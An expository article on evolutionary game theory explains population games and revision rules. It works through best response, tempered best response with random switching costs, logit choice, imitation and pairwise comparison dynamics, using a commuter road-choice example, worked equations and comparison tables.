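# Imperfect best response in evolutionary games: how payoff-dependent switching shapes convergence, cycles and steady states

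## Population games and the rules by which players revise

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour in a large population changes as its members repeatedly face the same strategic situation and adjust. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price opened the field in 1973, but Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, traces game dynamics to George W. Brown, who devised the first ones around 1950 to compute equilibria. In the biological models a strategy spreads because its carriers leave more offspring, while in economics it spreads because people choose it. The simplest assumption about those choices is that anyone who reconsiders picks the strategy with the highest payoff at that moment. Models of imperfect best response loosen this assumption, often by making the probability that a player switches depend on how much they stand to gain.

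### A game with very many players

In a population game, a large number of players choose from the same list of strategies, and each player is too small to affect the others noticeably. The population state is the share of players using each strategy at a given moment. A strategy's payoff depends only on this state, not on which players use which strategies.

Traffic is the standard example. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of eighteen people, mostly students in Bonn, choose 200 times between a main road and a side road. With n drivers on it, the main road took 6 + 2n units of time and the side road 12 + 3n. A driver earned 40 minus the travel time. To make a population game of this, replace the eighteen drivers by many thousands, each of whom adds correspondingly little to the traffic, and write x for the share on the main road. The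 payoffs become

main road: 34 − 36x
side road: 54x − 26

and the main road's advantage is the difference, 60 − 90x, or 90(2/3 − x). Each road pays less the more people use it. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* concerns mainly games with this structure, which theorists call anti-coordination games; there the choice is between *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025)'s two options of a new production plan and a known technology.

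A Nash equilibrium is a population state in which every strategy in use has a payoff at least as high as every other strategy's, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If everyone took the main road, its payoff would be −2 and the side road's would be 28. If everyone took the side road, its payoff would be −26 and the main road's would be 34. Neither state is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is x = 2/3, where both roads have a payoff of 10. This does not quite maximize the drivers' total payoff. In the eighteen-person game, the equilibrium has twelve drivers on the main road and six on the side road, for a total of 180, while a split of eleven and seven would give 181.

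The small game also shows why the model assumes a large population. With thirteen drivers on the main road and five on the side road, the trip takes 32 units on the main road and 27 on the side road. A driver who switches to the side road saves only 2 of the 5 units, because her own arrival slows it. With many thousands of drivers this effect becomes negligible, and a driver can take the current travel times as given. Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, compare such a player to the price-taker of market theory, who ignores her own influence on prices and need not worry about retaliation.

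To reach equilibrium by reasoning, people would have to understand the whole game and anticipate what everyone else will do. They might instead reach it by adjustment. The Bonn data give some reason to consider this, because the median number of drivers on the side road was 6 in every session, yet the numbers kept fluctuating until the end. A theory of adjustment must also specify when people reconsider their choices and what they do then.

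### When players reconsider, and what they do

In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2014) assumes that players revise their strategies with inertia and myopia. Inertia means that people reconsider only occasionally, which is plausible when the game is one of many things in their lives. Myopia means that they respond to current conditions without forecasting. The two assumptions support each other, since a strategy that does well today will probably still do well tomorrow if others are slow to switch.

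To model inertia, we give each player an alarm clock that rings at random times. Each ring is a revision opportunity, a moment when the player may change strategy. The clocks are independent, and each follows a Poisson process, so the chance of a ring in the next instant does not depend on when the last one came. We choose the unit of time so that each clock rings once per unit on average. After one unit, about 37 per cent of players will not yet have had a revision opportunity. If the clocks rang twice as often, play would follow the same path at twice the speed.

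A revision rule gives the probability ρᵢⱼ that a player using strategy i switches to strategy j when her clock rings. This probability may depend on the payoffs and on the population state, and the choice of rule reflects assumptions about psychology. A rule may require a player to know every strategy's payoff, or only her own and one acquaintance's. The switching probabilities may change smoothly or abruptly as payoffs change.

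### Inflow minus outflow

The revision rule determines how the population moves. To derive this motion, suppose there are N players and a short time dt passes.

1. About N·xⱼ·dt revision opportunities go to players of strategy j, because they make up the share xⱼ.
2. Of these players, the fraction ρⱼᵢ switches to strategy i. That brings N·xⱼ·ρⱼᵢ·dt new players to i, and adding up over all j gives the inflow.
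3. Meanwhile N·xᵢ·dt opportunities go to players of i itself, and the fraction ρᵢⱼ of them leaves for each other strategy j. Adding up over all j gives the outflow.
4. Subtract the outflow from the inflow, then divide by N and by dt.

What remains is the general equation of motion:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

The first term is the inflow to strategy i and the second is the outflow from it. In the road game, if a is the probability that a revising side-road driver moves to the main road, and b the probability of the opposite move, then dx/dt = (1 − x)a − xb.

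If 18,000 drivers are split evenly between the two roads, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, about 90 drivers on each road get a revision opportunity in a hundredth of a time unit. About 36 leave the side road and 9 leave the main road, so the main road gains a net 27 drivers, or 0.0015 of the population. That is a rate of 0.15 per unit of time, which matches the formula's 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1.

With the same fixed probabilities, the share on the main road stops changing at x = 0.8, where inflow and outflow are both 0.08. This is a steady state, a population state that the dynamic leaves unchanged, although individual drivers keep switching roads. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the side road's payoff at x = 0.8 is 12 higher than the main road's. Drivers who switch with fixed probabilities ignore payoffs, so they have no reason to end up where payoffs are equal. Whether steady states and Nash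 equilibria coincide depends on the revision rule.

The equation tracks expected numbers, while real clocks ring at random. A theorem that Sandholm credits to Thomas Kurtz (1970) justifies ignoring the difference. For any fixed length of time and any margin of error, the probability that the random process stays within that margin of the equation's solution throughout approaches one as the population grows. The theorem requires a rule that changes smoothly enough with the state, and it does not extend to an infinite horizon, because over a long enough time a noisy population can reach any state. This construction remains the usual starting point. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (2026) calls it the standard microfoundation, and *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) uses the same independent clocks for players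 who revise whole policies, which are plans for what to do in each of several situations.

### The best response dynamic

The benchmark rule is also the bluntest one. Every player with a revision opportunity moves to a currently best strategy, whatever the payoff gap, which is the best available payoff minus the payoff of the player's present strategy. Put this into the equation of motion. A strategy that is uniquely best receives everyone who revises elsewhere and loses nobody, so its share grows at the rate 1 − xᵢ. Every other strategy loses all its revising players and gains none, so its share shrinks at the rate xᵢ. In one line,

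dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x

where BR(x) is the set of population states in which everybody uses a best strategy against x. The sign ∈ ("is one of") replaces the equals sign because several strategies may tie for best, and then more than one direction is possible.

This is the best response dynamic. Gilboa and Matsui formulated it in 1991 for players who are rational but do not foresee the effects of their moves. Josef Hofbauer wrote it as the differential inclusion above in 1995. Brown's "fictitious play" from around 1950 is mathematically equivalent, though Brown meant it to describe a learning process.

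In the road game, when the share x of drivers on the main road is below 2/3, the main road is better and dx/dt = 1 − x. When x is above 2/3, the side road is better and dx/dt = −x. A population that starts at x = 0.2 follows x(t) = 1 − 0.8e^(−t) and reaches 2/3 after about 0.88 time units. One that starts at 0.9 gets there after 0.30. From then on, the only path consistent with the rule stays at 2/3. All drivers are indifferent there, so the rule by itself would allow dx/dt to take any value from −2/3 to 1/3, but if the share drifted above 2/3 every revising driver would choose the side road, and if it drifted below, every revising driver would choose the main road.

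The benchmark reaches the equilibrium, though in a strange way, and its steady states are exactly the Nash equilibria in every population game. Travel times in the table are in minutes.

| Share on main road | Faster road | Time saved by switching to it | Revising drivers on the slower road who switch | Speed of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | main | 42 minutes | all | +0.800 |
| 0.600 | main | 6 minutes | all | +0.400 |
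| 0.660 | main | 36 seconds | all | +0.340 |
| 0.666 | main | 3.6 seconds | all | +0.334 |
| 0.667 | side | 1.8 seconds | all | −0.667 |
| 0.900 | side | 21 minutes | all | −0.900 |

### Full speed for a few seconds' gain

A driver switches at her next opportunity whether she could save 42 minutes or 3.6 seconds. The speed of x falls from 0.8 to 0.334 down the first four rows only because fewer drivers remain on the side road to switch. When the population reaches 2/3, a third of its members per unit of time are therefore still moving onto the main road, and this movement stops abruptly.

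The assumption that players are certain to switch to a strategy with a higher payoff is roughly what anyone would expect when the payoff gap is large, but it is least believable when the gap is small. Gaps are small near the equilibrium of the road game, and near any equilibrium in which several strategies are in use. Whether the population returns to such an equilibrium after a small disturbance therefore depends on how people respond to very small payoff gaps.

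Best response also requires a driver at x = 0.666 to detect a difference of a few seconds in a half-hour trip. Gilboa and Matsui saw this difficulty and allowed players to respond to a state slightly different from the true one. This makes some players near the equilibrium choose the wrong road, but it does not make any of them hesitate.

### Sudden turns

Between x = 0.666 and x = 0.667 the payoffs barely change, but the speed jumps from +0.334 to −0.667 because a different strategy becomes best. With three or more strategies, such a switch creates a corner in the path. The population heads in a straight line towards the state in which everybody uses the current best strategy, then turns sharply when another strategy overtakes it. In rock-paper-scissors this happens repeatedly.

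Because of the jumps, the usual theorem that an equation of motion has exactly one solution from each starting point does not apply, and neither does Kurtz's approximation theorem, since both need a smooth enough right-hand side. Substitutes exist for the existence and approximation results, but uniqueness can fail. In a game where people want to do what others do, with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂ for two strategies, the strategies tie at x₁ = 2/3. From that state the population may stay forever, leave at once for either extreme, or wait a while and then leave, and all of these paths satisfy the best response dynamic. Sandholm suggests that rules with such jumps may be less natural for evolutionary models, but keeps them as ideal cases.

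Full-speed reactions and sudden turns have related causes, but a rule can remove the first without removing the second. If the chance of switching rises continuously from zero as the payoff gap grows, both disappear in the road game, because the gap is zero at the moment when the better road changes. With three strategies, sudden turns can remain. A player of the third strategy may be far below the best payoff when the second strategy overtakes the first as the best. Her chance of moving to the first then drops from a positive number to zero, and her chance of moving to the second jumps up from zero. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) notes these jumps for rules of this kind.

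### When players sometimes stay put

A new route takes some learning, and a commuter may sensibly keep the old one if switching would save only four seconds. In *Tempered Best Response Dynamics*, Zusai (2013) keeps the assumption that people who move go to a best strategy, but makes people more likely to move the further their payoff falls below the best one. A switching function Q turns this payoff gap into a probability of moving. In *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, Zusai (2018) instead gives players a cost of switching, and they move only when the improvement exceeds it. Other rules depart from the benchmark differently. Under logit choice, people sometimes pick inferior strategies, and the replicator dynamic describes people who imitate one another.

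If players sometimes fail to switch, and fail more often when little is at stake, it may be that only the timing changes in the road game, because the equilibrium at 2/3 is still the only state in which nobody has a reason to move. In other games, the order in which players move also matters. Players with the most to gain tend to switch first, and the payoffs for those who switch later depend on who has already moved.

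## Switching to the best strategy with a probability that rises with the payoff gap

People often keep what they have even when something better is available, which behavioural economists call status-quo bias. Zusai had this bias in mind when developing the tempered best response dynamic, in a 2013 working paper that became a journal article in 2018. The article cites a study of American 401(k) retirement plans, in which many employees keep their employer's default savings rate.

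Status-quo bias alone might only make people slow to switch. In the tempered dynamic, the bias also weakens as the payoff gap grows, and those who switch still choose a best strategy.

### The switching function and the cost behind it

A player with a revision opportunity looks at her payoff gap and switches with probability Q(gap). Three conditions on this function appear in the definition that Zusai (2018), in *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics*, gives:

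- Q is zero when the gap is zero.
- Q rises strictly as the gap grows from zero to some level q̄, which may be infinite.
- Beyond q̄, Q stays constant.

*Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* also requires Q to have a continuous derivative, a technical-looking condition that turns out to matter near an equilibrium.

Suppose that in the road game Q rises linearly with the payoff gap and reaches one at ten minutes. A revising driver who could save 42 minutes switches for certain, as before. With 6 minutes to save she switches with probability 0.6, with 36 seconds 0.06, and with 3.6 seconds 0.006. When the share on the main road is 0.666, it grows at a speed of 0.002 instead of 0.334.

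Where might such probabilities come from? Zusai (2018), in *Net gains in evolutionary dynamics*, derives them from a decision in which the player makes no mistakes but faces a cost of switching that varies from one occasion to the next:

1. The player's clock rings, and she observes the current payoffs.
2. She draws a switching cost q at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone and does not change over time.
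3. She subtracts q from the best payoff and compares the result with her present payoff.
4. She switches if the best payoff is still higher, which means that q is smaller than her payoff gap.

She therefore switches with the probability that her cost is below her gap, so Q is the cumulative distribution function of the cost. In the road example, costs are spread evenly between zero and ten minutes, so a driver with a 6-minute gap switches 60 per cent of the time, because 60 per cent of costs are below 6 minutes. The highest cost that anybody draws is q̄. If Q levels off below one, say at 0.8, then one draw in five gives a cost higher than any possible gap.

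A player draws a new switching cost each time, so Q does not divide people into flexible and stubborn types. The same driver may change roads one day and turn down the same saving a month later, perhaps because she is tired. Zusai notes that Kuzmics had already used random switching costs in 2011, in a model where evolution is also random.

Step 3 compares a one-time switching cost with the current payoff gap, which makes sense only for the myopic players of the previous section. A driver learns a new route once but saves time on every trip, so if she planned ahead, she would multiply the saving by the number of trips she expects to make. The population would follow the same path if players had no switching costs and were just randomly reluctant to switch, with the same Q.

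The randomness of the cost matters. In *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (2026), each player instead incurs a fixed penalty for any action other than an inherited default, and follows a logit choice rule, which sometimes selects inferior actions. A higher penalty raises the probability of the default action at equilibrium. Zusai's random costs apply to leaving whatever strategy the player currently uses, and some are arbitrarily close to zero, so they slow the population down without making any strategy permanently more attractive.

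### Worse strategies shrink faster

To find the equation of motion, put the rule into inflow minus outflow. Nobody moves to a strategy that is not currently best, so such a strategy has no inflow. Its players leave with probability Q(gap) when their clocks ring. Hence, for every strategy i that is not best,

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ Q(π* − πᵢ)

where π* is the best available payoff and πᵢ the payoff of strategy i. A uniquely best strategy loses nobody and receives everyone who leaves the others, so it grows at the sum of the terms xᵢ Q(π* − πᵢ). If several strategies tie for best, the departing players may divide among them in any proportion. Setting Q equal to one for every positive gap gives back the best response dynamic.

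Dividing by xᵢ gives the strategy's growth rate, −Q(gap), so a larger gap means a faster decline. Game theorists call a dynamic payoff monotone when strategies' growth rates have the same order as their payoffs. The replicator dynamic has this property because a strategy's growth rate there is its payoff minus the population average. The best response dynamic lacks it because every strategy that is not best has a growth rate of −1, however far its payoff is below the best.

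Take three strategies with payoffs 1, 0.9 and 0.4 and population shares 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and let Q(gap) = gap.

| Payoff | Share | Growth rate, best response | Growth rate, tempered | Growth rate, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | +4 | +1.4 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.32 |

Payoff monotonicity concerns only the order of the growth rates, so their signs can differ between dynamics. The strategy with payoff 0.9 grows under the replicator dynamic, because its payoff is above the average of 0.72, and shrinks under the tempered dynamic, because it is not the best strategy. But in both columns the growth rates of the two inferior strategies differ by 0.5, as do their payoffs. This always happens when Q(gap) = gap, so the ratio of one inferior strategy to another changes as it does in the replicator dynamic, even though people switch for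 different reasons.

The order is strict only up to q̄, the highest possible cost. If the payoff gaps of two strategies both exceed q̄, their shares shrink at the same rate, as under best response.

### A link to equilibrium refinements

Some Nash equilibria depend on a tie in payoffs that a few mistakes would break. A refinement is a stricter standard that rules out such equilibria. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, but make those that lose more payoff far less often than those that lose less. It keeps only the equilibria that such play can approach as mistakes become rare.

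Zusai argues that payoff monotonicity makes the outcomes of the tempered dynamic fit refinements better than those of the best response dynamic in some situations. A small game shows how this can happen. Strategy A earns the share of players using C, strategy B earns twice the share using D, C always earns −0.1 and D always earns −0.6. If everybody uses A or B, both earn zero, so every mixture of A and B is a Nash equilibrium. D is a worse mistake than C, so in Myerson's test D is much rarer than C. This makes A better than B, and the only proper equilibrium is everybody using A.

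Suppose the population starts with 30 per cent on A, 30 on B, 20 on C and 20 on D. Under best response, C and D stay equally common as they shrink, so B always earns twice as much as A. Everybody ends up playing B, the opposite of what the refinement selects.

Under the tempered dynamic with Q(gap) = gap, the ratio of C to D grows like e^(0.5t). It passes 2 after 1.39 time units, and from then on A is the best strategy. Players of C and D who switch then go to A, as do some players of B. But B's payoff gap shrinks to zero as C disappears, so switching from B to A dies out before all of B's players have left. The population approaches a state with about 71 per cent on A and 29 per cent on B. Tempering therefore reverses the drift towards the wrong equilibrium but does not bring the population to the right one, which fits the cautious "in some situations".

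*Empirical equilibrium* (2018) defines a related refinement of Nash equilibrium without using a dynamic. It keeps the equilibria that are limits of behaviour in which players never use a worse strategy more often than a better one. This condition orders the strategies' shares, whereas the tempered dynamic orders only their growth rates, so under that dynamic a bad strategy that starts out common can remain the most common for some time.

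### Arrival in finite time or endless approach

Suppose there are two strategies, and let x be the share of players using the first. The first strategy's payoff advantage is 0.25 − x, so a quarter of the population uses it in equilibrium. A narrow shortcut is similar, since it saves time until too many drivers take it. The population starts at x = 0.05, and the switching probability is Q(gap) = gap.

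Under the best response dynamic, everyone who revises takes the shortcut, so dx/dt = 1 − x and x(t) = 1 − 0.95e^(−t). The share x reaches 0.25 at t = ln(0.95/0.75), or about 0.24.

Under the tempered dynamic, a revising player on the second strategy switches with probability 0.25 − x, and so

dx/dt = (1 − x)(0.25 − x)

At the start only one in five of them switches, and the speed is 0.19 instead of 0.95. To solve the equation, write g for the remaining gap 0.25 − x. Then dg/dt = −g(0.75 + g), and separating the variables gives

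g/(0.75 + g) = (4/19)e^(−0.75t)

The share reaches 0.24 when g = 0.01. The left side is then 1/76, so e^(0.75t) = 16 and t is about 3.7.

The replicator dynamic gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.25 − x), which is the tempered speed multiplied by x. One interpretation of the extra factor is that a player must meet someone who uses the shortcut before she can copy them, and only one in twenty players uses it at the start. The initial speed is 0.0095, and x takes about 22 time units to reach 0.24.

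| Share on first strategy | Time, best response | Time, tempered | Time, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 7.9 |
| 0.24 | 0.22 | 3.7 | 22 |
| 0.249 | 0.235 | 6.8 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.236 | never | never |

The exact times depend on Q. With Q(gap) = 4 × gap, the tempered dynamic would reach 0.24 in a quarter of the time, about 0.92 units, but it would still never reach 0.25.

Under best response, the population reaches the equilibrium in finite time because it keeps moving at a speed of at least 0.75 until it arrives. Under the tempered dynamic, the distance to the equilibrium equals the payoff gap g, which determines how many players switch, so the population slows as it approaches and never reaches the equilibrium exactly. Close to the equilibrium, dg/dt is about −0.75g, so the distance shrinks by a factor of ten about every 3.1 units of time. In a population of 10,000,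 the share comes within one player of the equilibrium after about 9.8 units, so the failure to reach it exactly matters less in practice than in the equation.

Even the exponential form depends on the slope of Q at zero, which measures how common very small switching costs are. If Q(gap) is the square of the gap, almost nobody has a cost near zero, and the population needs about 122 units of time to reach 0.24. The distance then shrinks roughly like 1/t, which is slower than any exponential. If Q(gap) is the square root of the gap, very small costs are so common that the population reaches 0.25 after about 1.1 units. Requiring Q to have a continuous derivative rules out the square root, whose slope at zero is infinite, but allows the square.

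### One path from each starting point

The same slowing down removes the jump in the equation when there are two strategies. Under best response, the drivers in the road game come to rest at x = 2/3, where the speed jumps, whereas under the tempered dynamic the speed there is zero. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies such rest points for players who arrive one after another and each choose a best action once. Some of these points lie exactly on a jump, and finding them requires differential inclusions, the set-valued equations that also describe the best response dynamic.

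Tempering can also restore a unique path. In the game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, best response left open whether a population at the tie, x₁ = 2/3, would stay or leave. If the tempering function has a finite slope at zero, the population stays, because nobody has a reason to move first. A small disturbance still sends it away, slowly at first. With the square-root function, the speed is also zero at the tie, but the population can either stay or leave without any disturbance, so a continuous tempering function does not guarantee a unique path.

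With three strategies, tempering can still leave more than one possible path from the same starting point. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 earn their own population shares, x₁ and x₂, strategy 3 always earns −0.5, and the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Strategies 1 and 2 tie, and players of strategy 3 would gain 0.8 by switching to either. If the first to switch choose strategy 1, it becomes the better one and everyone who switches later follows. The same is true of strategy 2. Those switching could also split evenly and keep the tie. Each of these paths satisfies the tempered dynamic.

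Zusai handles such cases by dividing the population states into regions according to which strategy is best. The equation is smooth within each region, and the difficulties arise at the borders. Existing mathematical results on piecewise equations of this kind give conditions for a solution to be unique and stable. When payoffs differ from person to person, the borders cause less trouble because people's best strategies do not all change at the same moment.

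### Costs with a floor, a ceiling or a lump at zero

Suppose every switching cost in the shortcut example is at least 0.05, so that Q is zero for smaller payoff gaps. The population then approaches 0.20 from below, stopping short of the Nash equilibrium, and every share between 0.20 and 0.30 is a steady state. Zusai's conditions exclude this case by requiring Q to be positive for every positive gap, which makes the steady states exactly the Nash equilibria again. This requirement is demanding as a description of people, because some players who revise must have costs arbitrarily close to zero. That is plausible for a change of route but less so for a change of pension plan that always involves a form.

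When the ceiling on costs is low, the dynamic is close to best response. If costs are spread evenly between zero and 0.05, everyone switches as long as the gap exceeds 0.05, and the population reaches 0.20 in 0.17 time units, exactly as under best response. It then slows down, reaching 0.24 after 0.28 time units, compared with 0.22 time units under best response, and 0.249 after about 0.43. As the ceiling falls towards zero, the slow final stretch gets shorter and the dynamic approaches best response.

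Suppose instead that one revising player in ten has no switching cost, so that Q(gap) = 0.1 + gap for positive gaps. Q now jumps at zero, and so does the speed at which the population changes. The population reaches 0.25 after about 1.3 units of time, because a tenth of revising players would switch for any gain. The endless approach in the main example therefore depends on hardly anyone having no switching cost.

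Finally, let Q equal 0.25 for every positive gap. A player's switching cost is then zero with probability one quarter and otherwise too high for the player to switch. The population follows the same path as under best response but takes four times as long, arriving after about 0.95 units. *Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* defines "tempered" broadly enough to include this rule, since it requires only that Q be positive for every positive gap. The definition that requires Q to rise with the gap rightly excludes it, because someone who observed only the population's path could not tell these players from players who always take the best strategy but reconsider a quarter as often.

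## Logit choice, imitation and pairwise comparison

A tempered player errs only by sometimes keeping her current strategy. People also choose badly and often overlook the best option. Tempering affects whether a player switches, logit choice makes her pick random, and imitation and pairwise comparison limit the strategies she considers, usually to one.

The rules can be compared at a single population state, in which strategies A, B and C have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 and are used by 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the population. Rules that need a switching function use Q(gap) = gap/4, where the gap is the difference in payoff. Under tempered best response, a reviser using C switches to A with probability 3/4, and a reviser using B does so with probability 1/4. Nobody switches to B, although its payoff is 2 higher than C's.

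### Logit choice

Under logit choice, a player with a revision opportunity picks strategy j with probability

ρᵢⱼ = exp(λπⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ)

The precision λ sets how strongly payoffs govern the choice. At λ = 0 all strategies are equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches exact best response. Some authors, Sandholm among them, use a noise level instead, which is 1/λ. All revisers have the same probabilities, whatever they played before. If we count a player who picks her old strategy again as leaving and returning, the inflow to strategy i is its choice probability and the outflow is its share:

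dxᵢ/dt = exp(λπᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ) − xᵢ

The logit dynamic goes back to work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1998. Its steady states, called logit equilibria, generally differ from the Nash equilibria.

In the example with λ = 1, a reviser picks A with probability 70.5%, B with 25.9% and C with 3.5%. With λ = 3, the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.01%. The odds of A against B are exp(λ × 1), where 1 is the difference between their payoffs. Only payoff differences matter, so adding ten to every payoff changes nothing. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. An estimate of λ therefore means little without the unit of payoff, because a precision of 1 per euro is the same as 0.01 per euro cent.

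One derivation of the logit formula's exponential form assumes that the player adds a random shock to each payoff and picks the option with the highest total. This gives the formula exactly if the shocks are independent and follow the double exponential distribution. At λ = 1 such shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is more than the payoff difference between A and B, so B often has the higher total.

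The other derivation has no shocks. The player chooses a probability yⱼ for each strategy j. She maximizes her expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy −Σ yⱼ ln yⱼ, which is larger when the probabilities are more even, so she is penalized for concentrating them on one strategy. Setting the derivatives equal gives πⱼ − (1/λ) ln yⱼ = constant, so yⱼ is proportional to exp(λπⱼ). At λ = 1, her objective equals 3 if she chooses A for certain, 2.77 if she chooses the three strategies with equal probability, and 3.35 at the logit probabilities. *Generalized Perturbed Best Response Dynamics with a Continuum of Strategies* (Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy, 2021) replaces this entropy with other measures of spread and obtains other smooth rules, so the exponential form is a convenient choice within a larger family.

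Under logit choice, players have no reluctance to switch, so a player who already uses A, the best strategy, still leaves it at 29.5 per cent of her revision opportunities. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) adds reluctance in the same way as *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change*, with a fixed cost κ for leaving a default action. If the default is the player's current strategy and λ and κ both equal 1, a player using A leaves 13.3 per cent of the time instead of 29.5, and a player using C stays 9.0 per cent of the time instead of 3.5. As λ grows, the mistakes vanish but the cost remains, so the player switches only for a gain above κ.

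### Copying a more successful player

Many people who change their behaviour have only seen what somebody else does and how well it works. Helbing in 1992 and Schlag in 1998 turned this into a rule with two steps:

1. The reviser, who uses strategy i, meets a player drawn at random from the population. That player uses strategy j with probability xⱼ.
2. If j pays more than i, she copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise she stays with i.

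Write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Then, after a suitable choice of the time unit, ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊. Now consider the traffic between two strategies i and j. If i pays more, players move from j to i at the rate xⱼxᵢ(πᵢ − πⱼ) and nobody moves back. If j pays more, i loses players at the rate xᵢxⱼ(πⱼ − πᵢ). In both cases the net gain of i is xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ). Adding up over all j gives

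dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where π̄ is the population's average payoff. This is the replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of biological reproduction.

With a copying probability of a quarter of the payoff difference, the example moves at a quarter of this speed. The average payoff is 1.2, so A's share grows at 0.2 × 1.8/4 = 0.09. Counting the revisers who switch to A gives the same rate. A reviser on C meets an A player 20 per cent of the time and copies that player with probability 0.75, so 15 per cent of C's revisers move to A, compared with 5 per cent of B's. The inflow to A is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.09.

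Other kinds of imitation lead to the same equation. Suppose a player looks only at her own payoff, gives up her strategy with probability (4 − πᵢ)/4, and then copies whomever she meets. A player on C always gives up, and even a player on A does so a quarter of the time and may then copy somebody on C. More players move into A and more move out, 0.13 and 0.04 of the population per unit of time, but the difference is again 0.09. The replicator dynamic describes only net movement, so a researcher who fits it to population shares cannot conclude that people copy only those who do better.

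### Trying a strategy from the list

A commuter can also pick a route from the map, whether or not she knows anyone who uses it. The transport researcher M. J. Smith used a rule of this kind in 1984 to model drivers in road networks:

ρᵢⱼ = [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊

The only difference from the copying rule is the missing factor xⱼ, so a rare strategy is as likely to be drawn as a common one. Sandholm (2009), in *Pairwise Comparison Dynamics and Evolutionary Foundations for Nash Equilibrium*, studied the class of such rules, in which a reviser draws a candidate strategy at random and switches with positive probability if and only if its payoff is higher than that of her current strategy. The reviser needs to know only these two payoffs, whereas a tempered or logit player needs to know them all.

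In the example, a reviser on C draws A or B with equal probability. She moves to A with probability ½ × 0.75 = 0.375 and to B with probability ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. A reviser on B draws A half the time and accepts it with probability 0.25, so she moves with probability ½ × 0.25 = 0.125.

With two strategies, a player has only one alternative, and if its payoff is higher, it is also the best strategy. A tempered player and a player who compares pairs then face the same payoff difference and switch with the same probability. The driver with 6 minutes to save changes roads with probability 0.6 under both rules. If the pairwise player draws from the full list, including her own strategy, half her draws are of the strategy she already uses, and the population follows the same path at half the speed. An experiment with two strategies therefore cannot distinguish the two rules by the population's path.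 An experiment with three strategies can, because a tempered player never switches to the second-best strategy, while a pairwise player may.

### The Fermi function

Biologists and physicists often let players make mistakes when they copy. A reviser on i who meets a player on j copies her with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

This is the logit formula for a choice between two strategies. Physicists call it the Fermi function, because the same curve gives the chance that an electron occupies an energy level. It is common in models where players copy their neighbours in a network. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, surveys these models for physicists.

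With λ = 1, a reviser on C who meets an A player copies her with probability 0.95. A reviser on A who meets a C player still copies her with probability 0.05, and two players with equal payoffs copy one another half the time. In a well-mixed population the moves in opposite directions partly cancel, and the remainder is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ tanh(λ(πᵢ − πⱼ)/2)

The function tanh is nearly equal to its argument when the argument is small, and it levels off at 1 as the argument grows. If λ times the payoff differences is small, this dynamic is therefore approximately the replicator dynamic at speed λ/2, despite all the mistakes. If this product is large, an advantage of 20 attracts hardly more copiers than an advantage of 10.

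### One state under six rules

The table shows the percentage of revisers on each strategy who switch, and to which strategy; the others stay. Precision is 1 for logit and for the Fermi function. The last column shows how fast B's share changes.

| Rule | Revisers on A (payoff 3) | Revisers on B (payoff 2) | Revisers on C (payoff 0) | Speed of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | all stay | 100 to A | 100 to A | −0.300 |
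| Tempered best response | all stay | 25 to A | 75 to A | −0.075 |
| Logit | 25.9 to B, 3.5 to C | 70.5 to A, 3.5 to C | 70.5 to A, 25.9 to B | −0.041 |
| Pairwise comparison | all stay | 12.5 to A | 37.5 to A, 25 to B | +0.088 |
| Proportional imitation | all stay | 5 to A | 15 to A, 15 to B | +0.060 |
| Imitation, Fermi function | 8 to B, 2 to C | 15 to A, 6 to C | 19 to A, 26 to B | +0.087 |

The rules differ in their effect on B, the second-best strategy. Players who compare all the strategies have little reason to choose B, but players who look at one candidate at a time often find it before A, and it is a clear improvement for somebody on C. Under logit choice, B shrinks only because its share of 30 per cent is above its choice probability of 25.9 per cent. If 20 per cent of players used it, it would grow.

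*Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* derives most of these rules from one procedure. A reviser draws a random set of available strategies, finds the best one in it, and switches if the improvement exceeds a random switching cost. If the set always contains every strategy, this is the tempered rule. If the set contains a single strategy, the procedure gives pairwise comparison when all strategies are equally likely to be drawn, and imitation when they are drawn in proportion to their population shares. Logit choice needs a modified version, because logit players sometimes switch to a worse strategy, which a player who maximizes her gain after costs would never do.

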